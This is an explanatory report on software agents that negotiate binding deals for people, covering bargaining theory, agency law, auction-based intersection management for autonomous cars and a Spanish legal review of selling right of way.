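# Negotiating agents that bind the people they represent

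## How a negotiating agent works and what makes its deal binding

In automated negotiation, software reaches agreements for people and firms. A negotiating agent is the program that makes, answers and accepts offers, and its principal is the person or firm that it bargains for and that bears the result. Researchers have worked on such programs since the early 1980s. Simple agents have long traded on financial exchanges and placed last-second bids on eBay.

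Suppose a car owner is running late and has set her car's software to pay up to 40 cents to save a minute. At a busy junction, the software bids for a slot, a short period when her path across is reserved for her. It wins the slot, pays and drives the car through. At home, her thermostat buys electricity under a similar rule. It keeps the hall at 20 degrees but lets it cool to 18 when power costs more than 30 cents a kilowatt-hour. Nobody asks her before either deal closes, and she may learn of both from a monthly statement.

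In *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf*, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) expected household devices to renegotiate energy contracts by themselves, because people are too slow and too expensive for the work. They also suggested using agents to negotiate priority at junctions, which is a more unusual use because drivers there have never haggled. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) had argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that when two cars meet on a narrow road, the deadlock is worse because drivers have no custom of bidding for the right of way.

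Letting software negotiate and sign a contract is convenient, but the person it represents loses the chance to read the contract before it is signed. She has only her earlier instructions and the result to go on. She may want to know how the program reached the deal, whether she can get out of it, who is responsible if something went wrong, and how to tell whether the program served her interests.

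### The parts of an agent

Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020), in *The current state of automated negotiation theory*, describe the parts that nearly every negotiating agent has. It needs a model of what the principal wants, and this usually takes the form of a utility function, which gives every possible deal a number. Where a deal has several terms, the common shortcut is a weighted sum:

u(ω) = w₁e₁(ω₁) + w₂e₂(ω₂) + … + wₙeₙ(ωₙ)

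Here ω is a complete deal, in which ω₁ might be the price and ω₂ the delivery date. Each e scores one term, and the weights w record how much each term matters. The sum is easy to compute and explain, but it lets a deep enough discount outweigh a late delivery. That makes it a poor fit for someone who needs a wedding cake by Saturday, because no discount makes up for getting the cake on Sunday.

Preferences rank the possible deals, and the mandate defines which of them the principal has authorised the agent to agree to. Baarslag and colleagues compare the agent to a telephone company's helpdesk worker, who may offer a customer only a certain range of renewals and has to pass anything else up to someone with more authority. Distinguishing the mandate from preferences is useful because the two can set different limits. A party's limit price, the worst price it would still accept, is part of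 its preferences, but a principal may have good reason to give the agent a tighter limit.

Agents also need a protocol, which sets out who may say what, when, and what counts as acceptance. The best-known protocol for two parties is alternating offers, in which the agents take turns, and the agent whose turn it is may accept the last offer, make another or walk away. It cannot plead or give reasons. Other protocols let agents exchange arguments, and an agent then has to work out what a message means and whether to believe it before it can put a value on anything. An auction is also a protocol, with a rule for picking the winner instead of turns.

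The remaining parts of the agent are a strategy for making offers and a rule for accepting them. Suppose a seller's agent opens at $110 and comes down by $5 a turn, a buyer's agent opens at $70 and goes up by $5, and each accepts any offer at least as good as the one it was about to make. The seller's agent gets down to $90 just as the buyer's agent is about to offer $90, so they agree on $90. If the buyer's agent instead goes up by only $4 a turn, it answers the seller's $90 with $86. The seller's agent was about to ask $85, so it accepts, and the buyer pays $4 less than before.

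Many agents also account for delay by multiplying the value of a deal by δᵗ, where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline and δ is some number up to 1. If δ is 0.5, a deal at the deadline is worth half what it was worth at the start, so the agent does well to accept a middling offer early. An opponent has a large advantage if it can guess how fast deals lose value for the agent, or the lowest offer the agent will accept. Agents therefore tend to keep their acceptance rules secret, as Vente and colleagues note.

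### Dividing twenty dollars

Suppose a buyer will pay at most $100 and a seller will accept no less than $80. Any price in between leaves both of them better off than no deal. This range is the zone of agreement, and it is $20 wide. The two limits don't determine a price within it. Schelling observed that whatever price the parties name, at least one of them would have accepted a less favorable one, and the other knows it.

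The standard answer comes from the mathematician John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he set out conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet and asked which settlement meets them, without modelling offers and counter-offers. The parties should not settle on one deal when another would suit both of them better. If they would choose a certain deal from a wide range, they should also choose it from any smaller selection of those deals that includes it. If the situation is the same for both, they should gain equally. Nash proved that only the deal that maximizes the product of their two gains meets all these conditions.

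At a price p, the buyer gains 100 − p and the seller gains p − 80, so the product of their gains is (100 − p)(p − 80). This is 5 × 15 = 75 at $95 and 10 × 10 = 100 at $90, the highest value at any price. When money is a fair measure of what both sides want, Nash's solution always gives them the same profit.

The even split depends on Nash's assumption that the parties are equally skilled. Economists often relax this assumption by giving each side a weight. If the buyer's weight is three quarters and the seller's is one quarter, the buyer takes $15 of the $20 and the price drops to $85. When software negotiates for both sides, a difference between the programs can be enough to produce an uneven split. This report uses the term "agent quality gap" for the difference in results between principals that comes from one having a more capable agent. Nash also assumed that each side fully knows the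 other's preferences, which is not true of agents with secret limits. His $90 price is more useful as a benchmark than as a forecast, and researchers use it to measure how far agents' deals are from his solution.

When two sides bargain only over price, each dollar one gains is a dollar the other loses. Adding a second issue can leave both better off. Suppose the $90 deal has the goods arriving in three weeks, and delivery this week is worth $12 more to the buyer but costs the seller only $4. For fast delivery, the buyer would pay up to $112 and the seller would accept as little as $84. The zone of agreement is now $28 wide, and an even split at $98 gives each side a gain of $14, up from $10. Any price between $94 and $102 with delivery this week is better for both than the old deal. An agent can't find these deals if it knows only its principal's limit price.

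Nash's own illustration involves no money. Two people, Bill and Jack, own nine small items between them and value them differently. Bill values Jack's pen and knife more than Jack does, and the pen is worth 10 to Bill but 1 to Jack. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill the pen, a toy and the knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each measured in his own units. Because the two scales are different, these figures don't show that Bill did better than Jack.

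### What the agents of 2017 lacked

All of this assumes that the agent has the right numbers for what its user wants. Baarslag and colleagues asked why software that could bargain so well in research settings so rarely bargained for anyone in real life, and the lack of good numbers was first on their list of reasons. An agent can learn a user's preferences through questions, rankings or past choices, which is called preference elicitation, but users dislike being questioned. They favoured asking during the negotiation, and only when the answer is likely to improve the deal by enough to justify the bother of answering. In the example above, the buyer's agent would ask "what is delivery this week worth to you?" only once the seller's agent had shown that it could deliver.

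Even a willing principal may report her own preferences unreliably. Baarslag and colleagues cite research in which people reverse their preferences between outcomes when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. An agent that elicits a number under one description may therefore negotiate on the basis of a number its principal would reject under another.

The next gap was the lack of a long-term perspective. Most research had studied single encounters, but neighbours who trade power, or cars that share a route, meet repeatedly. An agent can therefore give way now in return for priority later, which turns two single-issue bargains into one where the parties can trade one issue against the other. If one encounter has two possible outcomes and the next has three, an agent that treats them together has six combinations to choose from. But nobody knows exactly what they will need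 next week, and preferences change. Someone who comes to live within sight of wind turbines may think differently about wind power afterwards, and an agent still relying on last year's answers would then misrepresent them.

The last gap was trust, because people hesitate to give up control to a program whose reasoning they cannot follow. A predictable program would be easier to trust, but an opponent can exploit predictability in a negotiation. Baarslag and colleagues wanted the user to understand the consequences clearly, while the agent's tactics stayed hidden from everyone else. They thought that for small stakes, a guaranteed range of outcomes might be enough, like the price range that Uber quoted before a ride.

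Language models have since changed the bargaining. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) already listed negotiation among the things AI agents could do, if imperfectly. Language models have also made it much easier to tell an agent what one wants. One online worker used a few plain sentences to describe acceptable tasks: preferably games and puzzles, nothing over 30 minutes, nothing under $10 an hour, and no audio recording. A model can use that description to rank a list of jobs, and can reasonably infer that the worker would probably not want to record video either.

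The improvement is limited, though. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between what an agent misunderstands and what the principal never managed to say. Better models reduce the misunderstandings, but they help much less when, for example, a buyer doesn't realize she cares about the delivery date until the goods are late.

### Three ways a deal can bind

A deal is binding when the principal cannot withdraw from it once the agent has agreed. Law, machinery and market rules can each prevent withdrawal, in quite different ways.

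A deal is legally binding when a court will enforce it or award damages for its breach. If a program closed the deal, the court also needs a rule of attribution, which treats the program's act as the act of a particular person. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, point out that software agents raise again the oldest questions of long-distance trade, including what makes a contract binding and what to do about a mistaken purchase. In their hypothetical example, a business owner's software markets a product well, so the owner lets it handle the sales too. It then sells the product for half its value, and the law determines whether the owner has to deliver at that price.

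Some deals are binding in practice, with or without a contract, because they can't be undone once they are carried out. After a car has crossed a junction while the others waited, nobody can hand back the slot it used. Nor can anyone return the power a thermostat bought once it has gone into warming a hall. In both cases, the parties can reverse only the payment.

A market's operator can also make deals binding through its own rules. It may declare every acceptance final, collect a deposit before anyone bids, or exclude members who back out. One of the questions Schelling asked about any negotiation was whether a party can withdraw an offer after the other side has accepted it, and at what penalty. A penalty fixed in advance makes a deal only partly binding. If either side may leave our $90 deal by paying the other $5, a seller who hears of a second buyer at $97 will pay the first buyer $5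 and keep $92, which is $2 more than the original deal would have brought.

In practice, a deal can be binding in one of these ways but not another. A court may hold a sale void long after the thermostat has used the power, and an operator may cancel a trade that a court would have upheld. Anyone who promises a principal that she can "undo" what her agent did should have to say which kind of binding can be undone.

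### Why a principal might want to be bound

An agent's deal binds its principal because people put little trust in a promise that the other side can drop. A principal who could always cancel would get worse offers, or none. A system that schedules cars through a junction cannot plan around a car that may give back its slot at the last second, and a seller who turns away other customers wants to know that this one will pay.

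Schelling's reason concerns being bound before there is any deal. He argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In his example, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he just says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller won't believe him. But the buyer could instead be an agent whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this, he can only take $16,000 or keep the house, so an agent who cannot concede can get a better price than one who can.

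In the $20 zone, for example, the seller would accept $80, but she forbids her agent to accept less than $95, and the buyer's agent knows it. This leaves only prices from $95 to $100. If the buyer's agent still maximises Nash's product using the seller's true limit of $80, it settles at $95, and her gain rises from $10 to $15. If it takes $95 as her true limit and splits the remaining $5 equally, it pays $97.50, and her gain rises to $17.50.

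The buyer's principal can also set a limit, such as a cap of $90, which is modest because it splits the gains evenly. But if the seller's agent has a floor of $95, no price satisfies both limits, and the principals lose a deal that each would have welcomed at any price between $80 and $100. Schelling anticipated this problem too, with an example of two people who bargain by post and may each sign an irrevocable offer before the other's letter arrives. Principals who load limits into software overnight and let the programs negotiate in the morning are in much the same position.

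Schelling's tactic also requires the other side to see that the agent's instructions are hard to change. A software agent's instructions are easier to change than those set by a board of directors, because the seller can edit a number on a settings page before the next offer comes in. If the program only reports a floor of $95, the buyer's agent has no reason to believe that the floor will be the same a minute later, so something outside the program has to prevent the seller from lowering it.

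Two of Schelling's minor points apply at least as well to software as to people. First, agents whose pay depends more on whether there is a deal than on its terms will much prefer even poor terms to stalemate. This matters when a vendor charges per closed deal. Second, a narrow mandate can protect against threats. Schelling described tariff negotiators who were instructed to discuss only cheese and cars. The other side could not threaten them with a punitive duty on some third product, because they had no power to take it into account. Similarly, a software agent that can negotiate only price and delivery date is hard to pressure with threats about anything else.

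### Actual and apparent authority

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, handles cases at the limits of an agent's mandate by distinguishing actual from apparent authority. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wishes it to act as it does. It has apparent authority when the other party reasonably believes that it may act for the principal, and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did.

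Both definitions follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American common law. They were written for people, and the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between one person and another. Open Casebook's teaching text *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that the two kinds of authority differ in whose belief counts. Actual authority depends on the agent's belief, so a thermostat, which has no beliefs, cannot meet the test. Desai and Riedl conclude that courts and legislators should not apply agency law as it stands to software, and that engineers should use it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. Statutes on contracts made by machines have mostly taken a different approach, attributing the machine's actions to a person.

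The distinction between actual and apparent authority matters because people who delegate a bargain can be bound to a price they told their agent not to accept. Suppose a seller privately tells her agent not to go below $95 but tells her customers that the agent handles all her sales, and the agent sells at $85. If the agent is a person, he had no actual authority to sell at that price and broke his duty to follow instructions. But what she told her customers gave him apparent authority, so she must honour the sale. She can try to recover her loss from him, but she could not recover it from a program, which has no assets.

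Apparent agency, however, can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed agent, according to *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. An agent therefore doesn't gain the power to go down to $60 just by announcing that it may. Nor can a customer reasonably believe that the agent may sell at $85 if the seller herself has told him that her floor is $95. Publishing a floor thus protects the seller legally and also strengthens her bargaining position in the way Schelling described. But she cannot publish her true limit of $80 without giving up her bargaining advantage, and apparent authority can override a limit that she keeps from the other side.

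## Cars that bid for right of way: how the auction works

A car's agent has only a few seconds at a junction to buy the use of a few square metres of road for a moment. The auctions build on an earlier system for reserving that space.

### Reserving a path

*A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) replaces the traffic light with a program called the intersection manager. Another program, the driver agent, runs each car. The paper compares the arrangement to booking a hotel room, where the guest gives the dates and the clerk accepts or refuses without explaining the hotel's policy.

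As a car approaches, its driver agent sends the manager a request with the car's arrival time, speed, lane, intended turn and size, and how hard it can brake and accelerate. The manager treats the junction as a grid of tiles. It simulates the car's path across the grid and checks whether another car has already reserved any tile for the time this car would occupy it. It first tries a path on which the car speeds up as soon as it enters and, if that is blocked, a path at constant speed. If either path is clear, the manager reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation that fixes when the car may enter and how it must accelerate while crossing. Otherwise it refuses, and the driver agent slows the car and asks again.

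No car may enter the intersection without a reservation, so a lost message delays cars but doesn't cause a crash. A driver agent that can't arrive on schedule cancels its reservation and requests another.

Queues need an extra rule because if the second car in a lane reserves tiles that the first car needs, neither can move, as the second can't get past the first. The manager therefore estimates each car's distance by multiplying its arrival speed by the time left until it arrives. A car due in six seconds at 10 metres a second counts as 60 metres away. If the manager refuses that car, it also refuses every car in the same lane that is more than 60 metres away, until a request from that lane succeeds.

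In simulation, reservations nearly eliminated delay, which Dresner and Stone measured as the extra travel time the junction causes. With one lane in each direction and enough traffic to overwhelm every traffic light they tried, a manager with a grid of four tiles added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip. With three lanes in each direction and cars free to turn, the average delay reached about 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. Computers drove every car in these simulations. Human drivers still need lights, and in simulations of mixed traffic, delay fell most sharply only once fewer than one car in ten had a human driver.

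The manager handles requests in the order they arrive. This rule is simple but can be wasteful, because one early request may block a dozen cars that could all have crossed together. The rule also treats a passenger about to miss a flight the same as one going shopping.

### Bidding for a path

Vasirani and Ossowski (2012), in *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks*, kept the reservation system but gave disputed space to the cars that bid most for it. A car's request to the manager already lists the tiles it needs and when it needs them, so the driver agent adds only one number, its bid. The bid covers all of these tiles as a bundle, because the car cannot cross with only some of them. Economists call a sale of such bundles a combinatorial auction.

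The auction runs in rounds. In the simulations, the manager collects bids for one second and then takes another second to choose the winners. It sends each winner a confirmation and each loser a refusal, and a new round begins. Any bid that arrived while the manager was choosing goes into the new round.

The manager looks for the set of bids with the highest total value in which no two cars need the same tile at the same moment. Suppose a car turning left bids $1.00, and its path crosses those of two oncoming cars that bid 60 cents each. The oncoming cars don't get in each other's way, and their bids total $1.20, so both win. If the turning car had bid $1.30, it would have crossed while the other two waited.

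A busy round can have 80 bids, and finding the best set of compatible bids for certain can take too long. The manager spends one second building sets and keeps the best one it finds. It builds each set one bid at a time, ruling out any bids that conflict with the one it just added. It usually adds one of the two highest bids left, but 15% of the time it picks a bid at random. In heavy traffic, the result was worth at least 95% of the best known set about 96% of the time. A car can therefore lose a round it should have won, and its owner couldn't tell from the refusal.

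A confirmed slot binds the manager more tightly than the car. For safety, the manager can't take back a slot it has granted, even if a much higher bid comes in a second later. The driver agent may withdraw, for example because traffic has slowed the car, and bid again with a new arrival time, but the new bid must be at least as high as the old one. Without this rule, an agent could deter rivals with an inflated early bid, then withdraw it and buy the same slot cheaply. An honest agent that bid 40 cents and then got held up must also bid at least 40 cents again, perhaps against different cars, and it may lose.

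When a car loses at the very edge of the junction, the distance rule shuts out the cars behind it. Vasirani and Ossowski argue that this keeps a low bidder from waiting forever. But the rule works lane by lane, so richer cars arriving in other lanes can still outbid the waiting car. In *Auction-based autonomous intersection management*, Carlino, Boyles and Stone (2013) treated that as a real danger and had the system scale up the bids of cars that had waited a long time.

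In Vasirani and Ossowski's simulations of one junction, where the average bid was a dollar, high bidders had about 30% less delay than low bidders. Bidding more than about $10 barely reduced delay any further, since even the highest bidder has to wait for the car in front. In light traffic, the auction caused about the same average delay as first come, first served, but in heavy traffic it caused noticeably more, because one high bid can hold up several other cars. The auction also refused up to four times as many requests as first come, first served.

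### Prices across a city

Vasirani and Ossowski's remedy was to send some of the traffic elsewhere. Each junction sets a reserve price, the minimum bid it will accept, for every road that leads into it, and keeps adjusting that price to demand:

p(t+1) = p(t) + p(t)·z(t)/s

Here p(t) is the current reserve price and s is the number of cars the junction will serve from that road. Excess demand, z(t), is the number of cars that want to cross minus s. Suppose the price is $2.00, s is 20 and 25 cars want to cross. Excess demand is 5, so the price rises by $2.00 × 5/20, or 50 cents, to $2.50. If the higher price then cuts demand to 15 cars, excess demand is −5 and the price falls by a quarter, to about $1.88.

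The paper sets s at half the number of cars at which a road carries the most traffic, so the road's price starts rising well before it jams. It also sets the minimum price at zero so that drivers on quiet roads would pay nothing. But the formula changes a price by a proportion of its current value, so a price that reaches zero can never rise again. A working system would need a small positive minimum, such as a cent.

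Reserve prices affect which routes cars take. In the simulations, each driver agent had a fixed bid and took the shortest route where no junction's reserve price exceeded that bid. Vasirani and Ossowski tried this on a simplified map of Madrid, with more than 11,000 cars setting out within 50 minutes. The auction with reserve prices gave shorter average trips than first come, first served on 30 of the 42 combinations of starting point and destination they studied. On one of the busiest, the average trip fell from 57 minutes to 27, while on the worst affected it rose from about 10 minutes to 12.5. Drivers who bid between $1.50 and $2.00 still had about half the delay of those who bid less than 50 cents.

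Across the city, then, the auction reduced travel time instead of adding delay. The improvement came from prices pushing cars off crowded roads, not from the auction itself, since adjustable prices without an auction produced a slightly lower average travel time. Under first come, first served, every simulated driver took the shortest route however crowded it was, so a good navigation app might have achieved some of the same improvement.

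### Paying one's own bid

In Vasirani and Ossowski's auction, winners pay what they bid. Suppose two cars want the same slot, which is worth 40 cents to the owner of car A and 25 cents to the owner of car B. If car A bids 40 cents, it wins, but its owner gains nothing because she pays what the slot is worth to her. A bid of 26 cents would also win, and would leave her 14 cents better off. But her agent has to guess how low it can bid. If it bids 20 cents and car B bids 22, car B gets the slot even though its owner values it less.

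Vasirani and Ossowski accepted this weakness because the payment rule that would make honest bidding the best strategy for bundles takes too much computing. In this example, low bids change who crosses first as well as reducing the auctioneer's revenue, which was the only effect Vasirani and Ossowski expected in practice. The ban on lowering a bid doesn't help because, as they acknowledge, an agent can start low and raise its bid gradually.

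Under a second-price rule, the highest bidder wins but pays the highest losing bid. If both cars bid honestly, car A bids 40 cents and car B bids 25, so car A wins and pays 25 cents, leaving its owner 15 cents better off. Bidding 30 cents would not have lowered the price, and bidding 20 would have lost the slot. Bidding above 40 cents changes the outcome only if car B also bids above 40, and then car A's owner pays more than the slot is worth to her.

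A second-price rule matters to principals because it shrinks the agent quality gap. When winners pay their own bids, a program that is better at guessing rival bids saves its owner money at every junction. Under a second-price rule, a program that simply bids the amount its owner sets does as well as any other, and she can check it by comparing its bids with her instructions. This holds for a single auction, but if losers can bid again two seconds later, an agent may do better to bid low and hope for a cheaper slot in the next round. *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (2020) draws on research into pricing in queues to design auctions for cars that arrive continuously.

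Carlino and colleagues used a second-price rule in which cars can add to the bid of the car at the front of their lane, because they can't move until it does. In their example, the front car bids 30 cents and a car behind it adds 20, for a total of 50. The best rival total is 40 cents, so the two cars win and pay that rival total, split in proportion to their bids. The front car pays 24 cents and the car behind pays 16.

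Sharing the cost gives cars a reason to bid low again. If the front car had bid 21 cents, the pair would still have won with a combined 41 cents, and the front car would have paid about 20.5 cents instead of 24. The car behind also takes a risk, because its 16 cents buys no priority in the next auction.

Carlino and colleagues simulated 30,000 trips in each of four American cities, with budgets from nothing to $5 a trip. To separate the effect of money from the effect of counting cars, they also tried a version in which every car's bid counted equally. They ran both versions with and without "system bids", which boost cars that have waited a long time or whose movement would help traffic flow. The table gives their results for the average trip, in rounded minutes.

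| City | Order of arrival | Equal bids | Auction | Equal bids with system bids | Auction with system bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 81 | 80 | 77 | 78 | 72 |
| Baton Rouge | 27 | 29 | 30 | 21 | 21 |
| Seattle | 79 | 49 | 44 | 60 | 58 |
| San Francisco | 31 | 31 | 27 | 27 | 26 |

In Seattle, the auction cut the average trip by 35 minutes, but equal bids achieved most of that reduction. In Baton Rouge, trips took longer under the auction than under order of arrival unless the system bids were on. In Seattle, however, the system bids lengthened trips. With system bids, the auction beat equal bids by no more than two minutes in three of the four cities. Carlino and colleagues asked for more trials before drawing strong conclusions.

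Levin and Boyles also modelled auctions on city networks in *Intersection auctions and reservation-based control in dynamic traffic assignment*. Their comparison with first come, first served suggested that the benefits came from the auctions' randomness. If so, a lottery might work as well without requiring anyone to pay.

### What a minute is worth

All these results depend on assumed bids. Vasirani and Ossowski drew most of their bids at random from a bell curve, and Carlino and colleagues assigned budgets at random. Neither team asked people how much they needed to save time, so neither study can show that slots go to those who need it most.

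Carlino and colleagues call the program that does the bidding a wallet. Ideally, they write, its owner would enter a total budget, a deadline and the most she would pay for the time saved. Even with these figures, the agent has to bid before it is clear what a slot is worth. At 40 cents a minute, a slot that saves our car owner 30 seconds is worth 20 cents to her, but it is worth nothing if she then loses those 30 seconds in a queue two blocks further on.

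Their working version avoids the question by dividing the remaining budget by the number of junctions left. With $3.00 and six junctions to go, it bids 50 cents. If it wins and pays only 20 cents, it has $2.80 for five junctions and bids 56 cents at the next. Its bids therefore tend to climb towards the end of a trip, whether or not the passenger is running late.

A better agent could check her calendar for a flight, or ask her one question before setting off, such as "What happens if you arrive ten minutes late?" It would learn more about this trip from her answer than from a standing rate of 40 cents a minute. Her bid would still depend partly on how much money she has, which is one of the main objections to selling right of way.

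She would also find it hard to check the agent's work afterwards. A monthly statement could list every slot and its price, but to judge whether the money was well spent, she would need to know how long she would have waited without paying. The intersection manager can best estimate that because it has the rival bids, but none of these designs requires it to give her the estimate.

### Agreement without a manager

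*Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes a system for small junctions where a manager would cost too much. The cars agree with each other by radio on the order in which they cross, using two kinds of message. In a Claim, a car states which lane it will use, where it will turn, when it will enter and leave, and whether it has already stopped at the junction. A Cancel withdraws the claim.

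Fixed rules decide between conflicting claims. A stopped car has priority over a moving one. Between two moving cars, the one that will leave the junction first has priority. Between two stopped cars, the one on the right has priority, as at an ordinary four-way stop. If that doesn't settle it, the one going straight has priority. If the cars are still tied, the one with the lower vehicle identification number wins. A car must broadcast its claim for at least 0.4 seconds before it enters, and it may not enter while a stronger claim stands.

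The cars don't haggle or pay, so a passenger in a hurry can't buy priority. The agreement is also less firm than a manager's confirmation. A car with the best claim as it approaches can still lose its place because another car has stopped at the line, and its claim is safe only once it enters the junction.

In simulations of a junction with one lane in each direction, most cars crossed without slowing down when traffic was below 0.3 cars a second. A four-way stop delayed each car by about 3 seconds even when no other cars were around, and a traffic light by about 18. The system handled up to about 0.7 cars a second before queues built up, twice as many as the four-way stop.

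A driver agent in this system could also lie to gain priority, by claiming to have stopped when it hasn't. It has little reason to lie about its path or exit time, because a false claim could cause a collision. In the auction, an agent that exaggerates its passenger's hurry risks paying for it, but a false claim to have stopped goes unpunished unless someone catches it. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues suggest spot checks with penalties, much as police enforce traffic rules today.

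### What exists on the road

No public road is known to have an auctioned junction. Santos, Fernández and colleagues (2020), in *Legal and Ethical Implications of Applications based on Agreement Technologies*, wrote that there are prototypes of systems in which software agents reach agreements for people, but that such systems are "still far from ready" for real-world use. They thought the key technology for auctioned junctions was already available and the remaining obstacles were legal and ethical. They may have overestimated the technology, since the results described here for reservations, auctions and claims all come from simulations, and the best of them assume that no human is driving.

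The standards bodies ETSI, which covers telecommunications in Europe, and SAE International, an engineers' association, have worked on common messages that cars can use to coordinate manoeuvres such as merging. Cars from different makers would need messages like these before they could bargain, but the messages don't create a market for right of way.

Western Sydney University's *Automated Negotiation Among Autonomous Vehicles* describes a very small physical trial, in which two four-wheeled robots enter a narrow road from opposite ends and negotiate which should reverse. Their negotiation is a procedure for resolving Schelling's deadlock between two cars.

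Newer experiments let cars negotiate in words. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, describes several. In CoLMDriver, cars exchange proposed actions and revise them using a program's criticism. The system then turns the result into points for the car to steer through. AgentsCoMerge uses dialogue to merge cars from a ramp. *LIDSA* (2026) instead uses a language model as the manager. The model assigns right of way based on what each approaching car intends to do and the traffic around the junction, before the cars reach the point where their paths cross.

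A car that negotiates in words could explain that its passenger is in labour, while a bid would convey only a high number. But a manager has no easy way to check such an explanation, and a driver agent could send it on every trip. Even if no car lies, cars that negotiate in language still need a shared picture of the scene, aligned timing, a dependable link between what they agree and how their controls act on it, and safety checks, according to the survey.

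## Whether right of way may be sold: a legal review of the auctioned intersection

A city that wanted to auction right of way at its junctions would need the legal power to charge for it. Santos and colleagues, a team of lawyers and computer scientists at Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid, checked Vasirani and Ossowski's auction against Spanish law and the European and international rules behind it. The team included Ossowski, one of the auction's inventors, but the review still finds legal problems with five of the auction's eight main features.

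### Eight plain statements

Lawyers can't easily check an algorithm for breaches of the constitution, so the computer scientists first described the auction in short, plain statements without technical detail. The lawyers compared each statement with the law and named any rule it broke. For each conflict, the team then decided whether to change the law, the auction or both. They reasoned that where the auction conflicts with a fundamental right, changing the law may be impossible, so the auction has to change.

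| How the auction works | Spanish law in 2020 | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Cars cross only in slots they have reserved | Traffic law does not allow fully autonomous cars | Amend the law |
| A manager gives each space to one car at a time | Traffic law does not provide for such managers | Amend the law |
| Cars must ask the manager for a slot | Complies | None |
| Sealed bids decide who gets a disputed slot | Complies | None |
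| The manager makes a profit | Complies if a private company runs it under a concession | None |
| Every bid must beat a reserve price | Conflicts with free use of public roads | Free crossing after a wait |
| The reserve price has no upper limit | Conflicts with the authorities' power to set a maximum | Cap the price |
| Each manager sets its price separately | Conflicts with duties of efficiency and cooperation | Cap the price |

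The auction itself passes legal review because Spanish law already provides for electronic auctions. The problem is the reserve price, which keeps out drivers who can't or won't pay it.

### Free passage and a maximum price

Roads in Spain are public domain, so nobody can own them privately. Spanish law distinguishes the common use of such property, which is free and open to everyone, from more intensive or exclusive uses that need a permit or a concession. Driving is the common use of a road, and Santos and colleagues treat it as an exercise of the freedom of movement. The authorities may still restrict driving for an objective reason, for example by keeping heavy lorries off a road at certain hours or reserving a street for its residents.

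A reserve price is a different kind of restriction, because a driver who doesn't pay can't cross at all. On a quiet road the price may fall to almost nothing, but she can't count on that. The review concludes that the auction as designed would violate freedom of movement. Its later statement that auctioned junctions do not violate this freedom makes sense only if the auction includes the proposed repairs.

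One remedy is to let a car cross for free after a set wait and tell the driver in advance how long the wait will be. Another is to make sure she has a free alternative route. Under either, drivers would be paying to save time rather than for the right to cross. Suppose our car owner values her time at 40 cents a minute and can cross for free after three minutes. She would pay at most $1.20 to cross at once, because at any higher price she would do better to wait. Someone who values a minute at $5 would pay up to $15, so free passage alone doesn't keep prices down for everyone.

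Santos and colleagues propose a maximum reserve price. Once the price at a junction reaches that maximum, the junction could stop taking reservations for a while. They don't explain how a car that has already waited would get the free crossing it was promised if the junction is closed.

Reserve prices shortened trips in the Madrid simulation by pushing cars off crowded roads, and both repairs also weaken that effect. A cap stops prices from rising just when a road is most crowded, and a driver who can cross for free has less reason to go another way. While she waits for her free turn, she also blocks the paying cars behind her. The team left measuring the repairs' effect on traffic to later work.

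### Crashes, interference and records

The review's discussion of liability is mostly about crashes. If the manager lets two cars into the same space at once, the manager is responsible. If a car enters at the wrong time or strays from its reserved path, the car's manufacturer could be responsible. If something breaks down in the junction, the manager must try to prevent an accident, but the car's designer could still be liable under the rules on defective products. The junction would need compulsory insurance and a fallback procedure for when the manager fails, as traffic lights have today.

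The car's owner, who doesn't appear in this list, would be more exposed if her agent bought a slot by mistake, for example by bidding $40 instead of 40 cents. The usual grounds for escaping a contract concern a person's flawed consent, and Santos and colleagues consider them a poor fit for a bargain between two programs. They call for reforming contract law but don't say who should pay the $40 in the meantime.

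The review treats illicit behaviour mainly as a computer security problem. The operator must guard against hacking, malicious code and attacks that overload the system. The operator also can't escape responsibility for discrimination or a breach of human rights by pointing out that a program made the decision, and anyone affected must be able to go to court. The review proposes much less for dealing with cars that cheat within the auction's own rules.

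The review concludes that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies and that independent inspectors should be able to audit the code. The operator should keep its records of bids and slots, usually for five years. These records would help an inspector judge whether a car's bids were worth the money. But they would also show where each car had gone over those years and how much its owner was willing to pay to hurry. The operator would have to protect that history while keeping it detailed enough to audit.

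### Rich and poor drivers at the same junction

Santos and colleagues conclude that the auction doesn't discriminate. The manager builds no profile of the driver and applies the same rule to every bid. Spain's constitution forbids discrimination on grounds such as birth, race, sex and religion, and the country's Supreme Court has accepted that some drivers may pay more in tolls than others.

This answers only a narrow version of the equality objection. Suppose two people will each lose an hour's pay if they miss the next slot. One earns $60 an hour and the other $12. The first can sensibly bid up to $60 and the second only $12, so the first crosses and the second waits. If they meet every morning, the second always waits. The bids reflect how much money people have as well as how urgent their trips are.

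The review suggests discounts for people on low incomes, disabled drivers, full cars and cleaner vehicles. Ambulances and fire engines would cross first and pay nothing. The manager could apply a discount by multiplying a bid. With a multiplier of five, the second worker's $12 would count as $60. But the low-income discount would require data on what people earn. The auction does not currently need this information, which is one reason the lawyers found it neutral.

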